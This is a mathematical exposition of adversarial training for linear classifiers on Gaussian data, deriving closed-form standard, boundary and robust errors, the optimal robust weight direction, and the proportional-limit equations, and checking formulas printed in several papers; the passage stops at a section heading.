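# Data covariance, attack norm and choice of regularizer in high-dimensional adversarial training

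## Linear classifiers, adversarial training and the proportional limit

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker has altered as harmfully as a fixed budget allows. It defends against adversarial examples, which are inputs that a trained model misclassifies even though they are so close to ordinary ones that a person may not notice the difference. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the defence practical in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* with a quick way of generating such inputs. The underlying worst-case optimization is older, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) traces it to the statistician Abraham Wald.

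Ordinary training minimizes the loss on the training examples, while adversarial training minimizes the loss after the attacker has moved each example to the position within reach where the loss is highest. In one of the 2014 experiments on handwritten digits, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of altered images after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training.

Linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the images. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that increased the classifier's loss, the error rate rose to 99%.

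The worst shift of an input has a simple formula for a linear classifier, but for a neural network it generally has none, and practitioners approximate it by following gradients. When the data are Gaussian, we can use the linear formula to calculate the errors of adversarial training without running it, and so work out how they depend on the data covariance, the attack norm and the regularizer.

### The data and the classifier

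An input x is a list of d numbers, called features. In the model, x follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the data covariance. The eigenvalues of Σ are the variances of the data along its principal directions, so inputs vary more along directions with larger eigenvalues.

Each input carries a label y, either +1 or −1. A fixed vector w⋆, the true weights, generates it. First compute the score z = w⋆·x/√d. Then add noise and take the sign:

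y = sign(z + τξ), with ξ a standard Gaussian number.

This is the probit model, and τ sets the noise level. At τ = 0 the label is the sign of w⋆·x. When τ² equals the variance of z, a quarter of the labels differ from that sign, so no classifier can have an error rate below 25%.

The factor 1/√d keeps the score at ordinary size however many features there are. The product w⋆·x is a sum of d terms, and its spread grows like √d if the individual weights have ordinary size.

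A linear classifier with weights w predicts the sign of w·x/√d. Its margin on an example is y w·x/√d, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when the example lies far from the decision boundary. Training without an attacker minimizes

Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d) + λ r(w)

over w. Here g is a convex loss that never rises as the margin grows, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−t)) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). The function r is a penalty on the weights, often half their squared length, and λ is its strength. The penalty does more than discourage large weights. If some w gets every training example right, then multiplying it by an ever larger constant drives the logistic loss towards zero, and without a penalty there is no minimizer to speak of.

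*A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (Tanner, Vilucchio et al., 2024) and *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis et al., 2026) use this model. *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi, 2020) instead uses a Gaussian mixture, which draws the label y first and then the input from a Gaussian centred at yμ, so the two classes form clouds around μ and −μ. *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis, 2020) analyses both models.

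| Source | Data | Attacks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi | Gaussian mixture | ℓp balls | none |
| Taheri and colleagues | mixture, or one Gaussian with labels from w⋆ | ℓp balls | squared length |
| Tanner and colleagues | one Gaussian with labels from w⋆ | ellipsoids | squared length |
| Vilucchio and colleagues | one Gaussian with labels from w⋆ | ℓp balls, ellipsoids | ℓr norms, matrix norms |

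### The attack set

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input, chosen from an attack set that is usually an ℓp ball, ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. With p = 2, the Euclidean length of δ is at most ε. With p = ∞, which the digit experiment uses, every feature can change by up to ε simultaneously.

These balls treat all features alike. To make some directions easier to perturb than others, Tanner and colleagues use an ellipsoid. An attack matrix V, symmetric and positive definite, allows exactly the perturbations with

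δᵀV⁻¹δ ≤ ε².

With two features, a budget ε = 1, and a diagonal V with entries 4 and 1, the condition becomes δ₁²/4 + δ₂² ≤ 1. This is an ellipse that reaches 2 units along the first axis and 1 unit along the second, so the attacker can perturb the first feature more. In general, a larger diagonal entry of V allows a larger perturbation of that feature. Multiplying V by 4 has the same effect as doubling ε, so Tanner and colleagues fix the overall size of V and let ε set the strength of the attack and V its shape.

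Papers differ in whether they use V or its inverse to describe the same ellipsoid. Vilucchio and colleagues define the size of a perturbation as √(δᵀMδ), so their matrix M is V⁻¹, and a large entry means that a perturbation in that direction counts as larger. But their theorem on the limiting errors uses wᵀMw for the size of the weights, which is correct only if M is V. It is safest to check any formula in this literature against the ellipse above.

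Whoever trains the classifier may not know the attack, so training has its own shape, given by the defence matrix D, and its own strength ε_t. These need not match the attack's V and ε.

### Why the attack costs every example the same

Adversarial training puts the attacker inside the training problem:

minimize over w: Σᵢ max over allowed δᵢ of g(yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ)/√d) + λ r(w).

As written, this is a minimization with a separate maximization inside it for each example, but the maximizations all have the same solution up to a sign.

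The loss g never rises with the margin, so the attacker maximizes the loss by minimizing the margin. The perturbed margin is y w·x/√d + y w·δ/√d, and only the second term depends on δ, so the attacker can ignore x. The minimum of the second term is the same for both labels because the attack set is symmetric, meaning that if δ is allowed, so is −δ. This minimum is −ε‖w‖∗/√d, where ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm, the largest value of w·δ over perturbations of unit size.

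An ℓ∞ attacker moves each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score w·x by ε|wⱼ| for each feature, or ε‖w‖₁ in total. An ℓ2 attacker moves directly against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. For general p, Hölder's inequality gives a maximum reduction of ε‖w‖ₚ⋆, where ‖·‖ₚ⋆ is the dual norm and 1/p + 1/p⋆ = 1.

A change of variables reduces the ellipsoid to the ℓ2 case. Substituting δ = V^(1/2)u turns the condition δᵀV⁻¹δ ≤ ε² into ‖u‖₂ ≤ ε, and w·δ into (V^(1/2)w)·u. This is an ℓ2 attack on the weight vector V^(1/2)w, so the largest drop is ε‖V^(1/2)w‖₂ = ε√(wᵀVw).

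In the two-feature example, weights of (2, 3) give √(wᵀVw) = √(4·4 + 1·9) = 5. The perturbation that achieves this against a positive example is (−1.6, −0.6). It lies on the ellipse, since 1.6²/4 + 0.6² = 1, and it lowers w·x by 3.2 + 1.8 = 5. Swapping the weights to (3, 2) leaves the vector's length unchanged but puts the larger weight on the first feature, which the attacker can change more. The largest possible reduction in w·x then rises to √40, about 6.3.

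Substituting the worst case back, with the dual norm of whichever attack set the training assumes, removes the inner maximization:

minimize over w: Σᵢ g(yᵢ w·xᵢ/√d − ε_t‖w‖∗/√d) + λ r(w).

For a defence matrix D, the subtracted term is ε_t√(wᵀDw)/√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a term of this kind for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks, with the ℓ1 norm of the weights inside the loss. Taheri and colleagues point out that the same derivation works for ℓp attacks with any p ≥ 1.

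Adversarial training of a linear classifier is therefore ordinary training with every margin reduced by the same amount, which depends only on w. The problem also stays convex in w, because the shifted margin is concave in w and g is convex and nonincreasing. Neither property holds in general for nonlinear models, and Taheri and colleagues identify the lack of a formula for the inner maximum as the obstacle to extending their analysis to random-feature models.

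### Standard, boundary and robust error

The standard error of a trained classifier is the share of unperturbed test points, drawn from the training distribution, that it misclassifies. The robust error is the share that it misclassifies after the attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly when unperturbed but misclassifies after some allowed perturbation.

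Robust error is standard error plus boundary error. A point the classifier already gets wrong counts as a robust error because the zero perturbation is always allowed. The remaining robust errors, which make up the boundary error, are points the classifier gets right but the attacker can flip.

Let s = ε‖w‖∗/√d be the most the attacker can reduce the margin, where the attack is now the one used at test time rather than the one assumed in training. Standard errors are the points with a margin below 0, boundary errors are those with a margin between 0 and s, and robust errors are all points with a margin below s.

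The robust error uses the label of the unperturbed point x, even when the attack moves x across the true boundary, where w⋆ would assign the other label. The changed prediction still counts as a mistake, so even a classifier with w = w⋆ and noiseless labels has a positive boundary error.

### The proportional limit

Classical statistics fixes the number of features d and lets the number of examples n grow, so the weights converge and finite-sample effects vanish. This is a poor approximation when there are as many features as examples. The proportional limit sends n and d to infinity together, with the sample ratio α = n/d held constant. Because the number of weights grows with the data, sampling noise never averages out of w. The angle between the trained weights and w⋆ approaches a fixed value, and the cosine of that angle, measured with Σ, is the alignment.

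It may seem odd that anything becomes predictable here, since a new training set gives new weights and hence a new error. The first part of the explanation holds for any fixed w. A test point enters the errors only through the two scores w⋆·x/√d and w·x/√d, plus the label noise. The scores are jointly Gaussian, so their variances and their covariance describe them completely:

ρ = w⋆ᵀΣw⋆/d, q = wᵀΣw/d, m = w⋆ᵀΣw/d.

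Together with the shift s and the noise level τ, m and q determine all three errors. Two weight vectors with the same m, q and s therefore have the same errors, even if their entries differ. The mixture model behaves similarly, and Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi give its robust accuracy in closed form as Φ((μ·w − ε‖w‖∗)/√(wᵀΣw)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

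Second, these few numbers are averages over d coordinates, so they barely fluctuate when d is large. If the entries of w were independent standard Gaussians, ‖w‖₂²/d would have mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/d), which is 0.14 for d = 100 and 0.045 for d = 1000.

This estimate is only a heuristic, because the trained weights all come from the same minimization over the same examples and so are not independent. The papers in the table give proofs. Three of them use a comparison theorem for Gaussian processes, which goes back to Gordon, to replace the random training problem with one over a few scalars. Tanner and colleagues instead analyse an iterative algorithm that converges to the trained weights. In each case the errors converge in probability to constants, so the chance that a single training run's error differs from its constant by more than any fixed tolerance goes to zero.

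The proportional limit describes problems of modest size well. Tanner and colleagues found good agreement between the predicted curves and simulations with d = 1,000, and Taheri and colleagues found it with only 200 features, averaging over 20 runs. Those simulations used Gaussian data, so they are not evidence that real data behave the same way. To argue that the predictions extend beyond Gaussian data, Vilucchio and colleagues appeal to universality results, which show that non-Gaussian inputs lead to the same limits in many related learning problems, but they leave the proof for adversarial training open.

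### How the budget must scale with dimension

The shift s = ε‖w‖∗/√d must stay comparable to the margins as d grows. If it tends to zero, the attack has no effect in the limit, and if it diverges, the attacker flips every point and all classifiers perform equally badly. The margins are of order one by construction, so the size of the dual norm ‖w‖∗ determines how ε should scale with d.

Suppose that the entries of w are of order one. Then ‖w‖₂ grows like √d, which cancels the factor 1/√d in the shift s, so an ℓ2 budget ε can stay constant as d grows. The same holds for an ellipsoidal attack if the eigenvalues of V stay between fixed positive bounds. For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the sum of the d absolute values and grows like d. The shift is then of order ε√d, so ε must shrink as 1/√d to keep s of order one. For general p, the dual norm grows like d^(1/p⋆), so the budget must scale as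 d^(1/2 − 1/p⋆) = d^(1/p − 1/2).

Whether the ℓ∞ budget shrinks as 1/√d or stays fixed makes a large difference. When Σ is the identity, labels are noiseless, and the classifier's weights equal w⋆, which has Gaussian entries, a budget of 0.5/√d shifts the margins by about 0.40 standard deviations of the score. The attacker can then flip about 31% of the points. At d = 200, this budget moves each feature by only 0.035 of its standard deviation. If ε is instead fixed at 0.5, the shift at d = 200 is 5.6 standard deviations, and the attacker can flip practically every point. Goodfellow and colleagues explained adversarial examples the same way in 2014, as the result of many tiny changes to the input adding up to one large change in the output.

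Two other derivations give the same exponents. Taheri and colleagues use unit-length weights, whose ℓ1 norm grows like √d, and get an ℓ∞ budget of order 1/√d. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi start from the class centres ±μ. An attacker who could move a point by 2μ could turn one class into the other, so the budget should be a fixed multiple of ‖μ‖ₚ. When μ has ℓ2 norm of order 1 spread evenly over d features, ‖μ‖ₚ is of order d^(1/p − 1/2), as above.

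The estimate assumes that the weights are spread over many features. A weight vector with the same Euclidean norm but only a few nonzero entries has a much smaller ℓ1 norm, so an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of order 1/√d has little effect on the classifier.

The two versions of *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* give conditions that differ from this scaling and from each other. The first version (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) requires ε√d/d^(1/p⋆) to stay bounded, which is right for ℓ2 but lets an ℓ∞ budget grow as √d when it has to shrink. The 2026 version instead requires ε/(√d·d^(1/p⋆)) to stay bounded, which lets even an ℓ2 budget grow in proportion to d. Its appendix contains the same reduced loss as above, with ε‖w‖∗/√d subtracted from each margin, which implies that ε d^(1/p⋆)/√d must stay bounded.

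## Two ratios that determine the robust error

The errors of a linear classifier depend on the variance q of its score, the covariance m between its score and the true score, the shift s and the label noise. Some of this information is redundant. Multiplying w by a positive constant changes q, m and s but changes no prediction, and it does not help the attacker either, because the margins and the shift grow by the same factor. Once the scale of w drops out, two ratios remain. Tanner and colleagues use both of them:

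ϑ = w⋆ᵀΣw / √(w⋆ᵀΣw⋆ · wᵀΣw)

u = √(wᵀVw / wᵀΣw)

The alignment ϑ equals 1 when the classifier's weights w point in the same direction as w⋆. The exposure u is the ratio of how far a unit-strength attack can move the classifier's output to how much that output varies across inputs. For fixed label noise and attack strength, two classifiers with the same ϑ and u have the same standard, boundary and robust errors. Training therefore affects these errors only through ϑ and u.

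If Σ is the identity and the two-feature attack matrix has entries 4 and 1, weights (2, 3) have exposure 5/√13, about 1.39, while weights (3, 2) have exposure √40/√13, about 1.75. More generally, suppose that Σ and V have the same eigenvectors, with variance σⱼ and attack entry vⱼ along direction j. A classifier that uses only direction j has squared exposure vⱼ/σⱼ. For any other classifier, the squared exposure u² is an average of these ratios, weighted by each direction's share of the output variance.

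For an ℓp attack, the dual norm ‖w‖∗ replaces √(wᵀVw) in the definition of u, and everything in the next two subsections still applies. Vilucchio and colleagues prove limits of the same form for classifiers trained against ℓp attacks, with a budget rescaled with dimension.

### The errors in closed form

Two numbers decide what happens to a test point. One is the label signal, which is the noisy score whose sign gives the label. The other is the classifier's output. Divide each by its standard deviation:

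L = (w⋆·x/√d + τξ)/√(ρ + τ²)

O = w·x/√(wᵀΣw)

Here ρ is the variance of the true score w⋆·x/√d, so ρ + τ² is the variance of the label signal. L and O are standard Gaussians, and their correlation is

ϑ_τ = ϑ/√(1 + τ²/ρ).

This is the alignment, reduced to account for label noise. Without noise it equals ϑ, and when τ² = ρ it is at most 1/√2, even for a perfectly aligned classifier.

The classifier makes a standard error when L and O have opposite signs. To find how often this happens, draw a point from a round Gaussian cloud in the plane and let L and O be its coordinates along two unit vectors separated by the angle arccos ϑ_τ. The signs differ when the point falls into one of two opposite wedges, each as wide as that angle. The cloud is round, so the two wedges contain a share 2·arccos(ϑ_τ)/(2π) of the points:

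standard error = (1/π)·arccos(ϑ/√(1 + τ²/ρ)).

The exposure does not appear here, since no one has attacked the input. For the boundary error, note that the worst perturbation lowers yO by εu. It flips a correctly classified point when |O| is below εu. The density of |O| at ν is 2φ(ν), where φ is the standard Gaussian density, and a point with |O| = ν has the correct prediction with probability Φ(kν), where k = ϑ_τ/√(1 − ϑ_τ²). Hence

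boundary error = ∫₀^(εu) 2φ(ν)Φ(kν) dν.

Tanner and colleagues write the same integral with the complementary error function. For a fixed w, both formulas are exact in any dimension.

The sum of the two errors has a simpler form. A point survives the attack if its label is +1 and O > εu, or if its label is −1 and O < −εu. By symmetry these two events are equally likely, so

robust error = 1 − 2P(L > 0 and O > εu).

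The probability on the right can be written using Owen's T function, T(h, k), which is the probability that two independent standard Gaussians X and Y satisfy X > h and 0 < Y < kX. The robust error is then Φ(εu) − 2T(εu, k). Tanner and colleagues give a longer expression for the boundary error using the same function, which agrees with this one if their inverse cotangent is the branch that takes negative values for negative arguments.

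### Higher alignment lowers the robust error

Hold u fixed and raise the alignment. The derivative of P(L > 0 and O > εu) with respect to the correlation equals the joint density of L and O at the corner point (0, εu), which gives

∂(robust error)/∂ϑ_τ = −exp(−(εu)²/(2(1 − ϑ_τ²))) / (π√(1 − ϑ_τ²)).

This is negative, and ϑ_τ is proportional to ϑ, so the robust error falls as ϑ rises. Now hold ϑ fixed and raise the exposure. The threshold εu moves to the right and loses the points just above it that had positive labels:

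∂(robust error)/∂u = 2ε φ(εu) Φ(kεu).

This is positive, so more exposure always means more robust error.

The papers describe alignment differently. Tanner and colleagues observe that the standard error falls with ϑ while the boundary error rises with it, and they conclude that minimizing the robust error means balancing two competing objectives. Both observations are correct. The derivative of the boundary error with respect to ϑ_τ is

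(1 − exp(−(εu)²/(2(1 − ϑ_τ²)))) / (π√(1 − ϑ_τ²)),

which is positive. But the standard error falls at the rate 1/(π√(1 − ϑ_τ²)), which is faster, and the difference is exactly the negative derivative of the sum above. An appendix to their paper contains both terms, printed in a form that holds for noiseless labels, and adding them gives the same result.

This happens because the attacker can decide the prediction for every point with |O| < εu, so all of these points count as robust errors, whether or not the classifier got them right before the attack. Better alignment corrects some of the wrong ones, but each correction only moves a point from the standard error to the boundary error and leaves the total unchanged. Outside this band the attacker cannot change the prediction, so each corrected point lowers the robust error. The table shows the effect for noiseless labels and εu = 0.5, when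 38.29% of all points lie inside the band.

| Alignment ϑ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error | Wrong and outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20.48% | 23.96% | 44.44% | 6.15% |
| 0.9 | 14.36% | 26.26% | 40.62% | 2.33% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 38.29% | 38.29% | 0% |

The robust error is always 38.29% plus the value in the last column. The 38.29% is the share of points inside the band, 2Φ(εu) − 1. Even perfect alignment cannot bring the error below this share, and only a lower exposure can shrink the share.

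The standard error decreases with the cosine between w and w⋆ and, at fixed exposure, the boundary error increases. Vilucchio and colleagues state the reverse in one remark, which is inconsistent with their formula for the standard error because the arccosine is a decreasing function.

There is still a trade-off, but it is between alignment and exposure. Changing w usually changes both, and the classifier with the best alignment may rely on directions that are easy to perturb. In the noiseless example, a classifier with alignment 0.8 and εu = 0.25 has a robust error of about 32%, compared with 38% for a perfectly aligned classifier with εu = 0.5, even though its standard error is 20% and the perfectly aligned classifier's is zero.

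Dividing one derivative by the other gives the exchange rate. A small gain in ϑ_τ compensates for a rise in εu that is

φ(kεu) / (√(1 − ϑ_τ²) Φ(kεu))

times as large. At ϑ_τ = 0.8 and εu = 0.5 the factor is 0.71, so a gain of 0.01 in alignment pays for a rise of about 0.007 in εu. At ϑ_τ = 0.95 the same gain pays for only about 0.004. Most of the remaining mistakes then lie inside the band, where correcting them does not lower the robust error.

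### The direction with the lowest robust error

The two derivatives also determine the best classifier for an attacker with attack matrix V, if Σ and w⋆ are known. At fixed exposure the robust error falls with alignment, so the best classifier must have the highest alignment among all classifiers with its exposure. The scale of w does not matter, so fix it by setting wᵀΣw = 1. The task is then to maximize w⋆ᵀΣw with wᵀΣw = 1 and wᵀVw = u². Introducing a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint and setting the gradient to zero gives

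Σw⋆ = bΣw + cVw,

and therefore

w ∝ (bΣ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆.

This leaves a one-parameter family of candidates, since only the ratio of b to c affects the direction. The best member is the one at which a small change of w can no longer lower the robust error. At that point c is positive, because its sign is that of the ratio between the two rates at which the robust error rises with exposure and falls with alignment. The ratio b/c satisfies

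b/c = u²·(kφ(kεu)/(εuΦ(kεu)) − 1).

The right-hand side depends on w through u and k, so this equation doesn't give an explicit solution. In practice it is easier to vary b/c, compute ϑ and u for each value, and keep the b/c with the lowest robust error.

The formula is easiest to read when Σ and V have the same eigenvectors. The weight along direction j is then

wⱼ ∝ w⋆ⱼ / (b + c vⱼ/σⱼ).

Each true weight w⋆ⱼ is shrunk by a factor that depends only on vⱼ/σⱼ, which measures how exposed direction j is to the attack. Directions with a large variance and a small attack entry keep most of their weight, while those with a small variance and a large attack entry lose most of theirs. Two directions with the same vⱼ/σⱼ shrink by the same factor, even if one has a much larger w⋆ⱼ and is therefore more informative.

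If V is proportional to Σ, every direction is equally exposed and every factor is the same, so w⋆ is the best classifier at any attack strength and there is no trade-off. Otherwise w⋆ is generally not the best choice. The alignment is at its maximum there, so a small tilt away from w⋆ lowers it only to second order, while the right tilt lowers the exposure to first order unless Vw⋆ is proportional to Σw⋆. With noiseless labels, the tilt creates standard errors in proportion to its angle, but almost all of them lie inside the band, where the attacker could already flip the prediction.

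### The sign of b

For weak attacks b is positive as well, and as ε goes to zero the ratio b/c grows without bound and w approaches w⋆. When b is positive, (bΣ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆ is the direction given by fitting the labels by least squares with unlimited data and the penalty (c/b)·wᵀVw, where wᵀVw is the square of the attack's dual norm.

As the attack becomes stronger, b can reach zero, which gives w ∝ V⁻¹Σw⋆. This classifier has the highest ratio of alignment to exposure and is the limit of the least-squares solution as the penalty strength goes to infinity. For still stronger attacks, b can be negative, and the best direction then gives up more alignment than the least-squares solution does at any penalty strength.

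The equation for b/c implies that b is positive exactly when tφ(t)/Φ(t) > (εu)², where t = kεu. The left side never exceeds about 0.295, whatever the alignment, so b is negative whenever the best classifier has εu above about 0.54. At εu ≈ 0.54, the attacker can decide the prediction for 41% of the points. Below that, the sign of b also depends on the alignment and the label noise.

A negative b does not reverse the sign of any weight. If wⱼ had the opposite sign to w⋆ⱼ, flipping it would raise the alignment and leave the exposure unchanged, so w would not be optimal. Therefore b + c vⱼ/σⱼ is positive for every direction that w⋆ uses. As b approaches the lowest value that satisfies this condition, the weights concentrate on the least exposed directions. Under a strong attack, only points with unusually large outputs remain correctly classified, and having more of them can outweigh a considerable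 loss of alignment.

The ellipsoid shrinks weights by a factor, but other attack sets change them in other ways. For an ℓ∞ attack on data with identity covariance, the best classifier has the highest alignment for a given ℓ1 norm relative to its length. The same argument gives

wⱼ ∝ sign(w⋆ⱼ)·max(|w⋆ⱼ| − c, 0),

with some threshold c. Every weight loses the same amount, and those that start below the threshold become zero, so the best classifier ignores features that the labels do depend on.

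In regression with squared loss, the corresponding formula always has a positive b. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) defines the adversarial risk as the average of the maximum of (w·(x + δ) − w⋆·x)² over the allowed perturbations δ. For the ellipsoid this equals M² + 2√(2/π)·εMN + ε²N², where M² = (w − w⋆)ᵀΣ(w − w⋆) and N² = wᵀVw. The minimizer is w = (Σ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆ with c positive, except that it can be exactly w⋆ for weak attacks and zero for strong ones. The risk is convex in w, because a maximum of convex functions is convex and so is an average of them, although the paper calls the problem non-convex. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) also states that the risk is convex, and finds that the robust solution's risk on unperturbed data rises with the attack strength.

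### Perturbations that leave the true score unchanged

The argument for moving away from w⋆ depends on the robust error also counting attacks that carry a point across the true boundary. With noiseless labels and w = w⋆, every boundary error comes from such an attack. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study an attacker restricted to perturbations that leave w⋆·x unchanged.

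Such a perturbation must be orthogonal to w⋆, so the attacker cannot use the part of w along w⋆. The new reach is the smallest dual norm that can be obtained by subtracting a multiple of w⋆ from w, and it replaces ‖w‖∗ in the exposure. They prove that for ℓp attacks and Gaussian inputs with any covariance, the probability that a successful attack of this kind exists is 2Φ(εu′) − 1, where u′ is the reduced exposure. For noiseless labels, the robust error against this attacker is the ordinary robust error with u′ in place of u. The same substitution works for ellipsoids.

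When Σ and V are both the identity, the reduced exposure is u√(1 − ϑ²). With εu = 0.5, the restriction lowers the robust error from 40.6% to 24.5% at alignment 0.9 and from 38.3% to zero at alignment 1. Since w⋆ has both the highest possible alignment and zero reduced exposure, there is no trade-off between the two at the optimum, and w⋆ is the best direction under this version of the robust error for every V and every ε.

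The restricted attacker is weaker than one who only has to preserve the true label, since a perturbation can change w⋆·x without changing its sign. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore treat the error under the restricted attacker as a lower bound on the harm from label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error as an upper bound. The two bounds are far apart for a classifier close to w⋆, so the (bΣ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆ direction is the right target only if a changed prediction counts as a mistake even when the true label has also changed.

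## Equations that predict the trained classifier

Computing the direction (bΣ + cV)⁻¹Σw⋆ requires knowing Σ and w⋆. Training uses only n labelled examples, so the weights it returns mix signal with sampling noise. In the proportional limit, we can calculate the size of both parts in advance by solving eight equations in eight unknowns instead of minimizing over d weights.

### The four summary statistics

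Tanner and colleagues describe the trained classifier by four averages: m and q, which already appear in the error formulas, and P and A.

| Statistic | Definition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| m | w⋆ᵀΣw/d | covariance between the classifier's score and the true score |
| q | wᵀΣw/d | variance of the classifier's score |
| P | wᵀDw/d | squared reach of a unit-strength attack with the shape assumed in training |
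| A | wᵀVw/d | squared reach of a unit-strength attack with the shape used at test time |

The alignment is ϑ = m/√(ρq) and the exposure is u = √(A/q), so m, q and A determine all three errors. P does not appear in the errors, but training shifts every margin by ε_t√P, so m, q and A depend on it. If D = V, then P = A.

### How one example pulls on its own score

The first four equations depend on the loss g, the training strength ε_t and the way the labels arise. To see where they come from, leave one example out and train on the rest. Call its score under those weights ω. The weights have never met this example, so ω is Gaussian with variance q. Now put the example back. The loss pulls its score towards the correct side, while the penalty and the other examples resist. The score ends up at the t that minimizes

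(t − ω)²/(2χ) + g(yt − ε_t√P).

The number χ measures how easily one example can change its own score. Tanner and colleagues call this scalar V, and it is unrelated to the attack matrix. The example's pull is f = (t − ω)/χ.

For the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t) and a positive label, the pull has three cases. Let s_t = ε_t√P.

- If ω is at least 1 + s_t, the example exerts no pull.
- If ω is below 1 + s_t − χ, the pull is 1 and the score moves up by χ.
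- In between, the score moves to exactly 1 + s_t, and the pull is (1 + s_t − ω)/χ.

With an attacker, an example keeps influencing the weights until its score reaches 1 + s_t instead of 1, so more examples influence them.

The equations average this pull over examples. Let z be the true score of the example, and let E average over z, ω and the label noise. Then

m̂ = α E[f·(z − (m/q)ω)] / (ρ − m²/q)

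q̂ = α E[f²]

χ̂ = −α E[∂f/∂ω]

P̂ = α (ε_t/√P) E[y f].

The term (m/q)ω is the best estimate of the true score given the classifier's score, so m̂ measures how strongly the pulls correlate with the part of the true score that this estimate misses. q̂ is the strength of the noise that the pulls add to the weights, and χ̂ is the resistance from the examples to changes in the weights. P̂ is the extra resistance that the attack adds along directions that D makes easy to perturb, and it is zero when ε_t = 0. The published equations write m̂ as an integral against the derivative of the label probabilities, which gives the same value.

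### How the pulls determine the weights

The other four equations depend on the spectra of Σ, D and the penalty. Suppose for now that these matrices have the same eigenvectors. Along direction j, let σⱼ be the variance of the data, Dⱼ the defence entry and rⱼ the entry of the penalty matrix, which is 1 for half the squared length. Define

Hⱼ = λrⱼ + χ̂σⱼ + P̂Dⱼ.

For the purpose of computing averages, each trained weight behaves like

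wⱼ = (m̂σⱼw⋆ⱼ + √(q̂σⱼ) ηⱼ) / Hⱼ,

where the ηⱼ are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The first term is signal and the second is noise from the finite training set. Inserting this into the definitions gives

m = (1/d) Σⱼ m̂σⱼ²w⋆ⱼ²/Hⱼ

q = (1/d) Σⱼ σⱼ(m̂²σⱼ²w⋆ⱼ² + q̂σⱼ)/Hⱼ²

χ = (1/d) Σⱼ σⱼ/Hⱼ

P = (1/d) Σⱼ Dⱼ(m̂²σⱼ²w⋆ⱼ² + q̂σⱼ)/Hⱼ².

A equals the last sum with Dⱼ replaced by the attack entry vⱼ, and can be computed once the other eight numbers are known. As d grows, the sums approach averages over the limiting distribution of variances, matrix entries and true weights.

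The signal part of wⱼ is proportional to w⋆ⱼ/(χ̂ + λrⱼ/σⱼ + P̂Dⱼ/σⱼ). When D = V and the penalty is negligible, this has the same form as the best direction, w⋆ⱼ/(b + c vⱼ/σⱼ), with χ̂ in place of b and P̂ in place of c.

### Solving the equations

Each group of equations uses the output of the other, so the usual method alternates between them. It starts with guesses for m, q, χ and P, computes the four hatted numbers, uses them to update the guesses, and repeats until the values stop changing. For a general loss, each round takes a few one-dimensional integrals and an average over the spectra.

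The linear loss g(t) = −t makes it possible to follow the iteration by hand. It is convex and never rises, and every example pulls with f = y wherever its score lies. The first group then reduces to

m̂ = α√(2/π)/√(ρ + τ²), q̂ = α, χ̂ = 0, P̂ = αε_t/√P,

which leaves only P and P̂ to iterate. Take one example per feature, identity covariance, noiseless labels, ρ = 1, λ = 1 and ε_t = 0.5. Let half of the features have defence entry 4 and the other half 1, with true weights of the same average size in both halves. Starting from P̂ = 0, the formula for P gives 4.09, which raises P̂ to 0.25. That lowers P to 1.35 and raises P̂ to 0.43. The values settle at P = 0.51 and P̂ = 0.70.

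Hⱼ is now 3.80 for the easily perturbed features and 1.70 for the others, so training shrinks the first group 2.2 times as much. Compared with training at ε_t = 0, alignment falls from 0.62 to 0.58 and exposure to an attack of the same shape from 1.58 to 1.22. The standard error rises from 28.6% to 30.2%, while the robust error at ε = 0.5 falls from 63.7% to 57.0%.

### Which printed equations to trust

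The linear loss is also useful for checking formulas, because its training problem has an explicit solution. Setting the gradient to zero gives

(λI + (αε_t/√P) D) w = (1/√d) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

The right-hand side has mean α√(2/π)Σw⋆/√(ρ + τ²) and covariance αΣ, apart from a rank-one term that does not matter in the limit. This reproduces the expressions for m̂, q̂ and P̂ above, including the factor in front of P̂.

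The published versions disagree about that factor. Tanner and colleagues give ε_t/(2√P), and Vilucchio and colleagues, in their paper on regularization, give 2ε/√P. Both use the denominator λrⱼ + χ̂σⱼ + P̂Dⱼ, so their values of P̂ differ by a factor of four for the same P and average pull. The correct factor for this denominator is ε_t/√P. The ½ in Tanner and colleagues' version would be right if the denominator contained 2P̂Dⱼ.

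Tanner and colleagues also print P̂ with a minus sign in the main text and a plus sign in the appendix. The plus sign is correct, because the loss always pulls a score towards its label, so y f is never negative. A negative P̂ would mean that the attacker encourages large weights on the features that are easiest to perturb.

When D = Σ, P and q have the same definition, so their formulas must agree. The formula for P in Tanner and colleagues' appendix, which matches the one above, passes this check. The formula in their main text has q̂σⱼ² where it should have q̂σⱼ, so it fails unless all variances are 1. Vilucchio and colleagues' formula has the same error. The printed formula for A has an extra factor σⱼ throughout and fails the check with V = Σ.

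### Two ways to prove the equations

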